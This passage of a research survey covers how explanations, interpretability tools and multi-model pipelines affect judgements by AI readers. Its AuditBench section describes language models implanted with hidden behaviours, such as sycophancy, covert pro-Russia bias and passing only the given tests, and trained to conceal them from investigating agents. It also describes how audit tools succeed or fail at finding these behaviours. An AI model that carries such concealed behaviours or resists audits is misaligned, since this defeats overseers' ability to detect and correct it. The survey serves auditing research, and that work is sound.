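However, repeating a wrong answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the judge has to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. A model that is wrong once may well be wrong again in the same way. The improvement in the judges' predictions is better evidence. It was about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. Some of the improvement may have come from the judges attempting more predictions. They could conclude that the original answer didn't allow one, and the weaker judge's initial accuracy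 on one set of questions was 41%, lower than guessing would give.

People benefited much less. In a study with 28 participants, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The participants' comments help explain why. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. At other times, people relied on a detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

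### Explanations attached to solved examples

An explanation can also help without being about the case at hand. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, put feature attributions into the solved examples that precede a new question in a prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Find questions that the large model gets wrong, and keep those on which a much smaller model, usually GPT-2, is most confidently wrong.
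2. Use a feature attribution method on the small model to find the five words in each question that most support the correct answer.
3. Put each question in the prompt with its correct answer and a sentence naming the five words as important clues.
4. Add the new question, without any attributions of its own.

Average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 56.8% with ordinary solved examples in the prompt to 67.2% for GPT-3, and from 60.8% to 72.7% for GPT-3.5. Examples with step-by-step reasoning written by people gave only 58.0% and 62.9%.

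The attributions may explain only part of the improvement. When Krishna and colleagues chose the examples at random but kept the attributions, the averages were 59.3% and 62.0%, only slightly better than with ordinary examples. Choosing difficult examples probably mattered more. Some of the tests were also small. All the scores on the sarcasm task are multiples of 1/36, so it probably had 36 questions.

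*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that better isolates the effect of the explanations. It drew its examples from questions that the tested model had got wrong, and ran the prompts with and without explanations in words. Explanations by another model, o3-mini, raised average accuracy from 59% to 81% on detecting sarcasm and from 67% to 92% on evaluating logical expressions, but lowered it from 72% to 61% on English entailment. Explanations that the tested models wrote themselves were less reliable.

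The explanations generally had to match their examples. Swapping explanations between examples mostly lowered accuracy, and taking them from a different task lowered it on all six benchmarks, by 7.5 percentage points on average. It seemed to matter less whether a model's explanation reflected how the model had reached its answer. Choosing the explanations that scored highest on this raised average accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. But these scores are doubtful, because the two measures Dhaini and colleagues used disagreed on about half of the explanations.

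### What separates helpful explanations from harmful ones

The explainers in these studies had different information. In Zaninello and colleagues' study, they had the correct answer, and the solved examples in Krishna and colleagues' study also included correct answers. In Hong and Roth's study, the explanation came from the model whose behaviour the judge had to predict, so it could reveal beliefs that the question did not. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, had no information about the images that the judges lacked, and its explanations were as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones, so the judges still had to check them against the images.

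An explanation that makes a reader more lenient can also help or harm depending on how many of the answers are right. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess answers by Qwen3-8B with and without the reasoning that led to them. Qwen3-8B got 23% of the trivia questions right and 94% of the school mathematics questions. The judges could check the trivia answers only against their own knowledge. The table is derived from the paper's figures.

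| Judge and questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 40% → 87% | 24% → 0.2% | 75% → 95% |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 58% → 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, trivia | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 63% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trivia | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 76% → 84% |

Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer once it saw the reasoning. It therefore appeared to be very good at judging mathematics, where nearly every answer was correct, and very bad at judging trivia.

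Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges such as Claude and DeepSeek can use the reasoning to find errors. That may be true in individual cases, but on the trivia questions both judges mainly became stricter, which helps when three quarters of the answers are wrong. Their d′ did not improve, going from about 1.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek and from 1.9 to 1.6 for Claude. On a set with mostly right answers, the same strictness would have made them worse.

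The direction of the shift also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers, including the strong judges that had been strict with Qwen3-8B. In another experiment, inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and inserting false facts had a larger effect. Judges react to clumsy writing as well as to errors in an explanation, and a better explainer makes fewer clumsy mistakes even when its answer is wrong.

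## Agents that use interpretability tools

The readers in the previous two sections received all their material at once. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps and chooses its own actions. It gathers evidence as it goes, so an explanation can affect what it looks for as well as what it concludes. For example, if a summary leads an agent to suspect that a model resists being shut down, the agent may spend time asking the model about shutdown. Even if it interprets every answer correctly, it has less time left to find the model's real fault.

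### Searching for an implanted behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much different tools help an agent with this kind of search. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess, either by having them imitate conversations without confessions or by a stricter method, KTO, which also used confessions as examples of what not to do.

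The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can set a model's system prompt and chat with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an LLM judge checks whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time and ran the agent 16 times on each model, or 896 times per tool.

Three of the tools change how the model produces text. With *text completion*, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. With *user sampling*, the model writes the user's message, and with *prefilling*, the agent chooses the first words of the model's reply. Each tool has two versions. In one, the agent writes every prompt itself, and in the other, a helper model generates up to 100 prompts at a time.

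| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, agent writes the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, helper model writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, helper model writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, helper model writes the prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing system | 30.9% |
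| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the study. Faulty training data had caused many of the original KTO-trained models to write the user's next message, so the researchers retrained them and repeated all the experiments.

### Summaries that redirected the search

The summaries came from Petri, an automated system in which one model leads another through risky scenarios and a third scores and summarises the conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues ran about 318 of these conversations with each model. The agent could read summaries of the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

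The summaries made some behaviours easier to find and others harder. The agent identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Even accurate summaries could have this effect, because Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage, and the agent received only the most alarming conversations. The agent could evidently find the animal behaviour by asking, since it usually did so without the summaries.

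Honesty steering did more harm. This tool computes a direction from the difference between an honest and a dishonest response, then adds it to the model's activations. The agent sees the model's normal and steered answers to each question. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. A second steering tool, based on prompts that draw out confessions, presented its answers in the same format, yet it was one of the two best tools that work on the model's internals. The harm therefore probably came from the false admissions rather than the extra text.

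### Evidence that the agent missed

A tool can also produce good evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They checked each tool's output separately from the agent in two ways. In one, a model received all of the output in a single prompt and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. The second check may overstate the gap, because a judge that already knows the answer can recognise clues more easily.

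Part of the gap arose because agents did not use their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never used it. On models trained on documents, the helper-model version reliably revealed certain behaviours, but agents that had to write their own prompts found them in only about 15% of runs. When agents used prefilling, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

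Agents also misinterpreted what they saw. When a programming problem is impossible, one set of models writes code that passes only the given tests and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE labels for these models mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked only generic questions about puzzles and coding. For another behaviour, Petri's summaries directly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

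In one case, SAE labels helped the agent discover that the model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 8 of 16 runs with the labels and in 1 of 16 by chat alone. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed the bias. But this example is favourable to SAEs, which gave little benefit overall, and the researchers had used the same model to tune their tools. With activation oracles, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

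How much such tools helped also depended on how the models had been trained. On models that learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the five tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering lowered this average, and the other four must have averaged about 51%. On the KTO-trained models, the same five tools lowered average success by almost 4 percentage points.

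### Prompt edits as labels

Sheshadri and colleagues could score the agent because they had implanted the behaviours themselves. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had implanted, so they needed another way to establish the cause of each behaviour. Their method, CHIVE, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. It produced the Twitch and decompiler cases in the first section.

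The process starts with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations. The model under study answers each one 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave ranges such as 2 to 9. Opus then tests possible causes by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses each time. When it renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference.

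Each claim is that one of the selected edits would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To leave a margin for chance, the researchers label a claim true only if the rate changed by at least 50 points and false only if it changed by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because Opus considered them worth testing. The labels depend only on how the responses changed, so they are valid even if Opus was wrong about the cause.

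The reader sees the transcript, the proposed edit, a description of the behaviour, and how often the behaviour originally occurred. A model that does not know the result writes the description of the edit, so the wording cannot reveal the result. The reader cannot query the model being studied, since that would amount to running the experiment. CHIVE therefore mainly tests what a reader concludes from the information provided, while AuditBench also tests what information an agent looks for.

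### No improvement over the transcript

The first section gave three readers' AUC with and without NLA descriptions on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The table adds the other two tools.

| Reader | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

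No tool helped any reader. Most differences were 0.01 or less, but Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE. The tools also didn't help on claims about Qwen3-8B, or on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims, which included vague, confounded or hard-to-reproduce claims that the researchers later removed.

Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to get more from the tools. When they varied the number of queries and positions per query, Opus's AUC ranged from 0.012 below to 0.004 above its AUC with the transcript alone. On short transcripts, they gave Opus the NLA descriptions of every token at once. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. None of this produced an improvement, so poor use of the tools is a less convincing explanation here than in AuditBench.

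A better explanation is that the NLA descriptions were largely redundant with the transcript. The clues that an LLM judge found in the descriptions predicted the right label with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the reader with the transcript. Combining the two raised the reader's AUC by only 0.001. The descriptions explicitly stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Checking the descriptions at every position, including those the reader had not chosen, raised this only to 1.2%.

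Misleading output also played a part, as in the Twitch case. In a related experiment, Karvonen and colleagues used the findings of earlier investigations to train models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They helped the weakest of five readers predict the effects of edits but made the strongest readers' predictions worse. This fits the break-even rule from the second section that an explanation must be more accurate to help a better reader.

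### Treating silence as evidence

Opus's AUC changed only slightly with the NLA, but its answers changed more. It switched its yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and more than 80% of these switches were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Opus mainly became less likely to say that an edit had an effect, while its ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′) barely changed, from about 1.26 to 1.21.

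Perhaps Opus expected the descriptions to mention a real cause and took a missing mention as evidence against the claim. That would be reasonable if NLA descriptions usually included causes. But if a tool's descriptions include the causal link for only 0.6% of true claims, and never for false ones, a description without the link should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.994, which barely changes them.

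Two cases from an earlier run show that this inference can be right or wrong. In the first, a user asked for the best small model to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot answer questions in natural language. From the transcript alone, the reader gave this edit a 0.50 probability of changing the recommendation. The NLA descriptions never referred to the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the reader correctly concluded that the edit would have no effect and lowered its estimate to 0.25.

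In the second case, a user wanted a script introduction for a tabloid headline about a *Gilligan's Island* star who gave "the crew" more than expected. Gemma invented a story about the actor's secret donations to charity. Replacing "crew" with "fans" made this theme disappear. But the NLA description at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, not charity or people receiving gifts. The reader, which already considered an effect unlikely, lowered its probability estimate from 0.34 to 0.20.

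In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn about a similar inference in safety work. A model may have a mechanism for deception even if none is found in the part examined, so they recommend that a report state how much of the model it covers. For the readers in CHIVE, the equivalent would be knowing how often a tool mentions causes that are really there.

### When the cause is already in the prompt

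The tools failed in CHIVE, although they had done well in earlier audits of models with implanted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think the results differ because auditors need different information from the tools in the two cases. Implanted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. In the game of Taboo from the first section, for instance, an auditor can look for words in the tool's output that appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt itself, so the auditor has already seen it but needs to know whether it influenced the model.

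Comparing AuditBench with CHIVE cannot settle this, because the tasks differ too. The agent in AuditBench has to come up with the behaviour, while the reader in CHIVE only judges a claim about it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) provides an intermediate case. It trains 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled facts. Each model follows an implanted rule that uses one to four of the facts. An agent sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with output from one tool, and predicts the others.

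On models not trained to explain themselves, the agent predicted 75.0% of decisions correctly without a tool, 74.9% with SAE features and 74.6% with the logit lens. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the output, raised accuracy to 79.7%. The tools that describe activations therefore did not improve its predictions, even though the rules were implanted. The prompt again contained all the relevant facts, which supports Karvonen and colleagues' explanation.

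Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' scores without an agent. Relevance patching and a simpler gradient method distinguished the facts in a model's rule from other facts with an AUC above 0.79, while the SAE scores did no better than chance. Which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variance in the logit lens scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. Even a more skilled agent would have learned little about the rule from the SAE or logit lens scores. CHIVE did not test a gradient method, so it doesn't show whether one would help with natural behaviour.

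A tool's benefit has a formal limit as well. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc\* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the given information, then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term is the information that the tool adds to everything else the agent has, like I(Y; Z | X) in the second section. The limit is fairly loose, since 0.005 nats would allow an improvement of 5 percentage points, and a yes-or-no answer can carry up to 0.69 nats.

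The models' own explanations had a larger effect than most of the tools. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to give the true reasons for their decisions and others to cite facts that their rule did not use. True explanations raised the agent's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, while misleading ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%, a change within the margin of error. The harm may have been small because the agent could check an explanation against the ten decisions. Based on these figures, explanations would help on average if more than about 18% of the models gave true ones.

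How often an investigator identifies an implanted behaviour also depends on how the model was trained to have it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An LLM investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 16.3% when another model learned the quirk by imitating one of these models, and 10.8% when the researchers built the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how real faults might develop.

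Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the text ordinarily used to implant behaviours is unnatural in style and may leave an obvious trace. In most of their tests, the oracles also received the difference between the trained and original models' activations, which an auditor may not have. Such tools would therefore probably be worse at finding natural behaviours than implanted ones.

Implanted behaviours can also be easy to find without a tool. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the more often a model's output stated its implanted bias, the more successful an agent was at finding the bias without access to the model's internals (correlation 0.79). A tool that appears to work on such models might only find what is already evident from their outputs.

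### Tools as a source of ideas

CHIVE tests whether tools help a reader judge a hypothesis, but some researchers see the tools mainly as a way to come up with one. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which NLAs had suggested a cause for strange behaviour, including Claude's Russian answer to an English message. They described only the behaviour to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predated the NLA research, and asked for five possible causes. In ten attempts per case, the models' first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause 60% to 100% of the time.

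The researchers wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, a tool's correct suggestion is less useful if the agent would have thought of it anyway. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a related problem with agents that explain how parts of a model work. Their explanations sometimes matched published findings that they may have remembered from training, and there were few enough plausible answers that an agent could guess well without running any experiments. Evaluations therefore need to include an agent with the same knowledge but no tool. In AuditBench, that agent did better than the ones with Petri's summaries or honesty steering.

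## Errors passed along a chain of models

A *cascade* is a system in which each stage works from the previous stage's output, so every model in the middle is both a reader of the stage before it and an explainer for the stage after it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a cascade of four models. A Researcher, the only model that sees the company's financial filings, extracts figures from them. An Analyst then calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency.

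Singh and Pawar illustrate the danger with a hypothetical error in Boeing's cost of goods sold. The Researcher gives it as $71.2 billion when the correct figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent.

### What a handoff removes

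A handoff usually passes on a conclusion without four things that the next stage would need to judge it:

- *The source.* The Analyst receives the figure without the filing, so it cannot look the figure up.
- *The confidence.* A figure that the Researcher guessed looks the same as one that it copied from a table.
- *The rejected alternatives.* If the filing contains two similar figures and the Researcher picks one, the Analyst never learns about the other.
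- *The line between observation and inference.* The cost came from the Researcher's reading and the supply chain disruptions came from the Writer, but the report puts them in the same sentence.

A model can drop sources and doubts that were recorded at an earlier stage. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had two Claude models shorten notes on 60 claims. Each note qualified its claim, for example as an unconfirmed rumour, either in brackets or in labelled fields for source and certainty. Under tight word limits, Haiku 4.5 kept 14% of the bracketed qualifications and 30% of the labelled ones, while Sonnet 4.5 kept 41% and 56%. When Haiku had 25 words for eight notes, it turned 28% of the claims with bracketed qualifications into plain statements of fact, compared with 11% of those with labelled fields. Longer bracketed qualifications were no more likely to be kept than short ones.

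A model's correct judgement can get lost in the same way. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 sets of web pages about invented subjects. In each set, several pages repeat a claim that goes back to a single unreliable page. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the problem in 97 of the 100 sets. But when it answered from its own written summary of the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76. Attaching its verdict to the summary as a separate label reduced this to 3. However, the answering models almost always followed the labels, even wrong ones. When a weaker model mislabelled the unreliable claim, they accepted it in 159 of 164 cases.

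Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what a longer chain loses. Eight agents each played one round of a text game with hidden rules, then left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough space for all the rules. The table gives GPT-6.1-sol's average score out of 5 over the last four rounds, on the ten games where the chain lost most.

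| What each new agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note written from the full record of earlier rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| No handoff: one agent played all eight rounds | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did not lower the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. The loss was smaller over all 56 games, where the ordinary chain scored 3.77 and the single agent scored 4.41.

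Liu's explanation is that some rules take several rounds to work out. Until then, the evidence for them is a set of odd observations, which writers leave out because their importance isn't yet clear. Telling writers to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help (1.57). Wrong statements were rare in the notes but tended to persist. GPT-6.1-sol repeated them in the next note 60% of the time and corrected them 16% of the time.

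By the data processing inequality, a later stage cannot restore information that an earlier one dropped unless it can get the evidence another way, for example by rechecking the data source. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that human oversight at the end cannot recover information about confidence that was lost between two components.

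A chain of models can detect damaged evidence and still fail to recover from it. In Rahman's *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), GLM-5.2 processed 60 cases modelled on consumer complaints in three stages: a decision, an audit and an escalation. When Rahman shortened the evidence, removed parts of it or added contradictions, every correctly formatted audit output flagged the damage, but no escalation output recovered from it. This was a single run, and the model's own outputs determined what counted as recovery.

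### Checks at the end and at each handoff

Singh and Pawar inserted 346 errors into the Researcher's output on 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o, which did not have the filings, found 72.0% of the errors in the Researcher's output and 50.9% in the Reviewer's. A simple program that compared the numbers with reference values found 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively.

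Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as they turn into calculations and then prose. That is plausible, but some errors may instead have dropped out of the text. In a later experiment without checks, 96.8% of the errors were present after the first stage, 92.2% after the second, 65.9% after the third and 60.7% at the end. Most of the fall came at the third stage, the Writer's, probably because a short report has room for fewer figures. A wrong figure can still do harm after it is dropped, because a percentage or conclusion based on it may remain.

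The later experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four roles and compared three arrangements. A program again checked numbers against reference values. At a handoff, it also marked the wrong numbers and instructed the next model to use the corrected ones.

| Checks | Inserted errors in the final report | Reports free of inserted errors | Rated quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% (210 of 346) | 18.6% | 4.16 |
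| After the last stage only | 58.4% (202 of 346) | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| At each handoff | 16.2% (56 of 346) | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Checks at each handoff clearly helped. Singh and Pawar also conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but the comparison can't show this, because the check at the end could detect errors but couldn't correct the report. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is therefore variation between two runs of the same system. In the first experiment, the program still found two thirds of the errors in the finished reports, so a final check that could correct them might have removed many.

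Rated quality dropped because, in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next model removed the wrong figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap. The rating covered only internal consistency, so accuracy did not raise a report's score.

### Survival through three handoffs

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally an approved conclusion that they call "invisible". It moves on each time it escapes a check. The escape probabilities are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, so the predicted survival rate is

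P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

Of 1,000 errors, 246 would escape the first check, 119 the second and 106 the third. The measured rate was 16.2%.

Errors that escaped one check were more likely than others to escape the next, but multiplying the probabilities assumes that they were not. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The second and third checks caught only 5 of the 85 errors that the first had missed, while the formula predicts about 48. The same program ran every check, so an error it failed to recognise once, perhaps because of how the number was written, would usually escape again. The prediction would be even further off if some errors that escaped every check had not dropped out of the text anyway.

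The escape probability of 89.3% also makes the last stage look worse than it was. The figure seems to be a share of all 346 errors, but only about a quarter of them were still in the Writer's report when the third check ran. The check probably caught around 43% of the remaining errors.

For a chain without checks, the relevant factor is the share of errors each model passes on. In the figures above, the Analyst passed on 95% of errors, the Writer 71% and the Reviewer 92%, so the Reviewer removed very few.

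### Do errors grow or fade?

The name "snowball" suggests growth, but the number of inserted errors fell at every stage. Two other studies also found a net decline.

In *Hallucination Cascade* by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), two or three models took turns writing about topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and all the earlier texts. In chains of three, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last. Of the claims the researchers tracked from one model to the next, 35% were corrected errors, 19% weakened errors, 21% unchanged errors and 7% amplified errors. Another 11% disappeared, so part of the improvement came from dropping claims. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

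The order of the models probably exaggerates the improvement. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment and Llama-3-70B always came third, so the lower score at the end could reflect Llama's writing style. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. When GPT-5.3 came last, it scored 0.326 or 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it came first. Revision therefore seems to have helped, but by less than 0.1 instead of 0.15. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy was about the same in both positions, which suggests that the small loss of accuracy also came from Llama.

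*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied a pipeline for answering multiple-choice questions, in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak reports that the vast majority of failures left unrepaired by later stages began with the planner. However, the published figures give only the planners' error rates, which range from 0.8% to 40.5% depending on the model and benchmark, and not the share of failures they caused.

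The rule for assigning blame is also biased against the planner, because it blames the planner whenever all three models answer wrongly, even if the question was too hard for any of them. Finding out whether the planner misled the others would require running them without its answer. Barrak's figures imply that, across eight combinations of models, planners answered about 17% of the questions wrongly, while about 13% of the final answers were wrong, so the later models corrected more wrong answers than they introduced.

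| Study | What the later models saw | What counted as an error | Change from first stage to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar, without checks | The previous model's text | An inserted wrong number | 96.8% → 60.7% still present |
| Jamshidi and colleagues, three models | The prompt and all earlier texts | Content with little support in reference facts | Score of 0.422 → 0.272 |
| Barrak | The question and earlier answers | A wrong choice | About 17% → 13% of answers |

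The effects in all three studies go in the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable. A model that sees an exam question can solve it again, and a model that knows about DNA can correct a text about it. A model that doesn't have Boeing's filing can't correct the company's costs in either way, so most inserted errors could disappear only if the model left them out. Whether a model can correct an error probably matters more than the number of stages in the chain. The studies also count errors without weighing their consequences, and one surviving error can affect every conclusion that depends on it.

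Scoring only the final answer does not show what each stage did. *From Local Errors to System Failures* by Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) runs the same system twice, once with an inserted error, and measures how much each model's input and output change. In a simple chain with one type of error, the predicted change at the end is the change at the start multiplied by a factor for each stage. The chain amplifies the change if the product of these factors is above 1 and dampens it if the product is below 1.

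Yu and colleagues extend this to systems with branches and feedback. Their predictions of how strongly different systems would react had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the separate stages. The method predicts how much the content changes, not whether the answer becomes wrong.

### Errors that stay in memory

An assistant with long-term memory forms a chain with itself, because it writes notes on a conversation and reads them in later turns. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement into the third of 15 turns and followed it through the remaining 12. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B.

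Inserting the error raised the share of ordinary answers containing it by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo after one turn, but by only 4 and 7 points after 12 turns. The error lasted longer in the stored notes, and a direct question could bring it back after it had disappeared from ordinary answers, so checking only those answers would have missed it.

The error could return through the notes in memory or through the user, whose next question might take the false statement for granted. To separate the two routes, the researchers gave the false statement to only the memory or only the simulated user. The effect generally lasted longer through memory. In a test with Qwen, correcting only the dialogue partway through the conversation removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, correcting only the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%.

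When the model's memory was a running summary that it rewrote every turn, the error gradually disappeared, but it persisted when the memory stored each exchange separately. Xiao and colleagues included only conversations in which the error had entered the memory, so their results don't show how often errors enter it.

### Why agreement between stages is weak evidence

When the Reviewer approves the report on Boeing, four models appear to agree on the cost figure, but only one of them has seen the filing. How much an approval is worth depends on how often the model would also approve a wrong answer. If the earlier approvals don't affect its verdict, each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

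P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong)

Suppose the first model is right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so the odds that its answer is correct are 3 to 1. If two more models with the same accuracy each examine the evidence independently and reach the same answer, the odds rise to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If they just repeat the first model's answer, the probability stays at 75%, because they would repeat it whether it was right or wrong.

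Now suppose the two models review answers, and each approves 95% of right ones and 80% of wrong ones. Two approvals then raise the probability that an answer is right to only 81%. That figure is still too high if both models tend to miss the same errors, as language models often do and as Singh and Pawar's repeated checks did.

Many models don't take into account whether different pages depend on the same source. Jiao and colleagues gave 12 models 100 pairs of page sets. In each pair, the pages in one set all depended on a single source, and the pages in the other depended on two independent sources. The two sets differed only in two citations. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of the single-source sets and 93 of the two-source sets. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. The other nine models changed their answers much less or not at all.

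GPT-4o accepted the claim in all 200 sets, even though it correctly identified the single source in 59 of the 100 single-source sets when asked. In the earlier test with unreliable pages, the six models that most often accepted the claims mentioned agreement among several sources in 79% of the answers in which they accepted them. These models could see which page cited which, but a reader at the end of an ordinary chain often has only the last model's text.

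## Tests that change the explanation or the evidence

When a model has both the evidence and an explanation, neither its answer nor a high score shows which of them determined the answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave a language model yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. It got 91.8% right on one set of questions because every patient in that set had the finding it was asked about and the model almost always answered yes.

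To find out what determined a model's answer, researchers change either the explanation or the evidence, hold the other fixed and see whether the answer changes. There are four basic tests.

| Test | What the reader receives | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Only the evidence, or only the explanation | The missing input made a difference |
| Replacement | The evidence with another case's explanation | The content of the original explanation mattered |
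| False explanation | The same evidence with an explanation that supports a wrong answer | The explanation can outweigh the evidence |
| Changed evidence | The same explanation with evidence that supports a different answer | The evidence still counts when the explanation is there |

Most examples below come from medical imaging. In these, the reader is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The evidence is a scan, and the explanation is a radiologist's report or a short claim about the scan.

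### Removing one input

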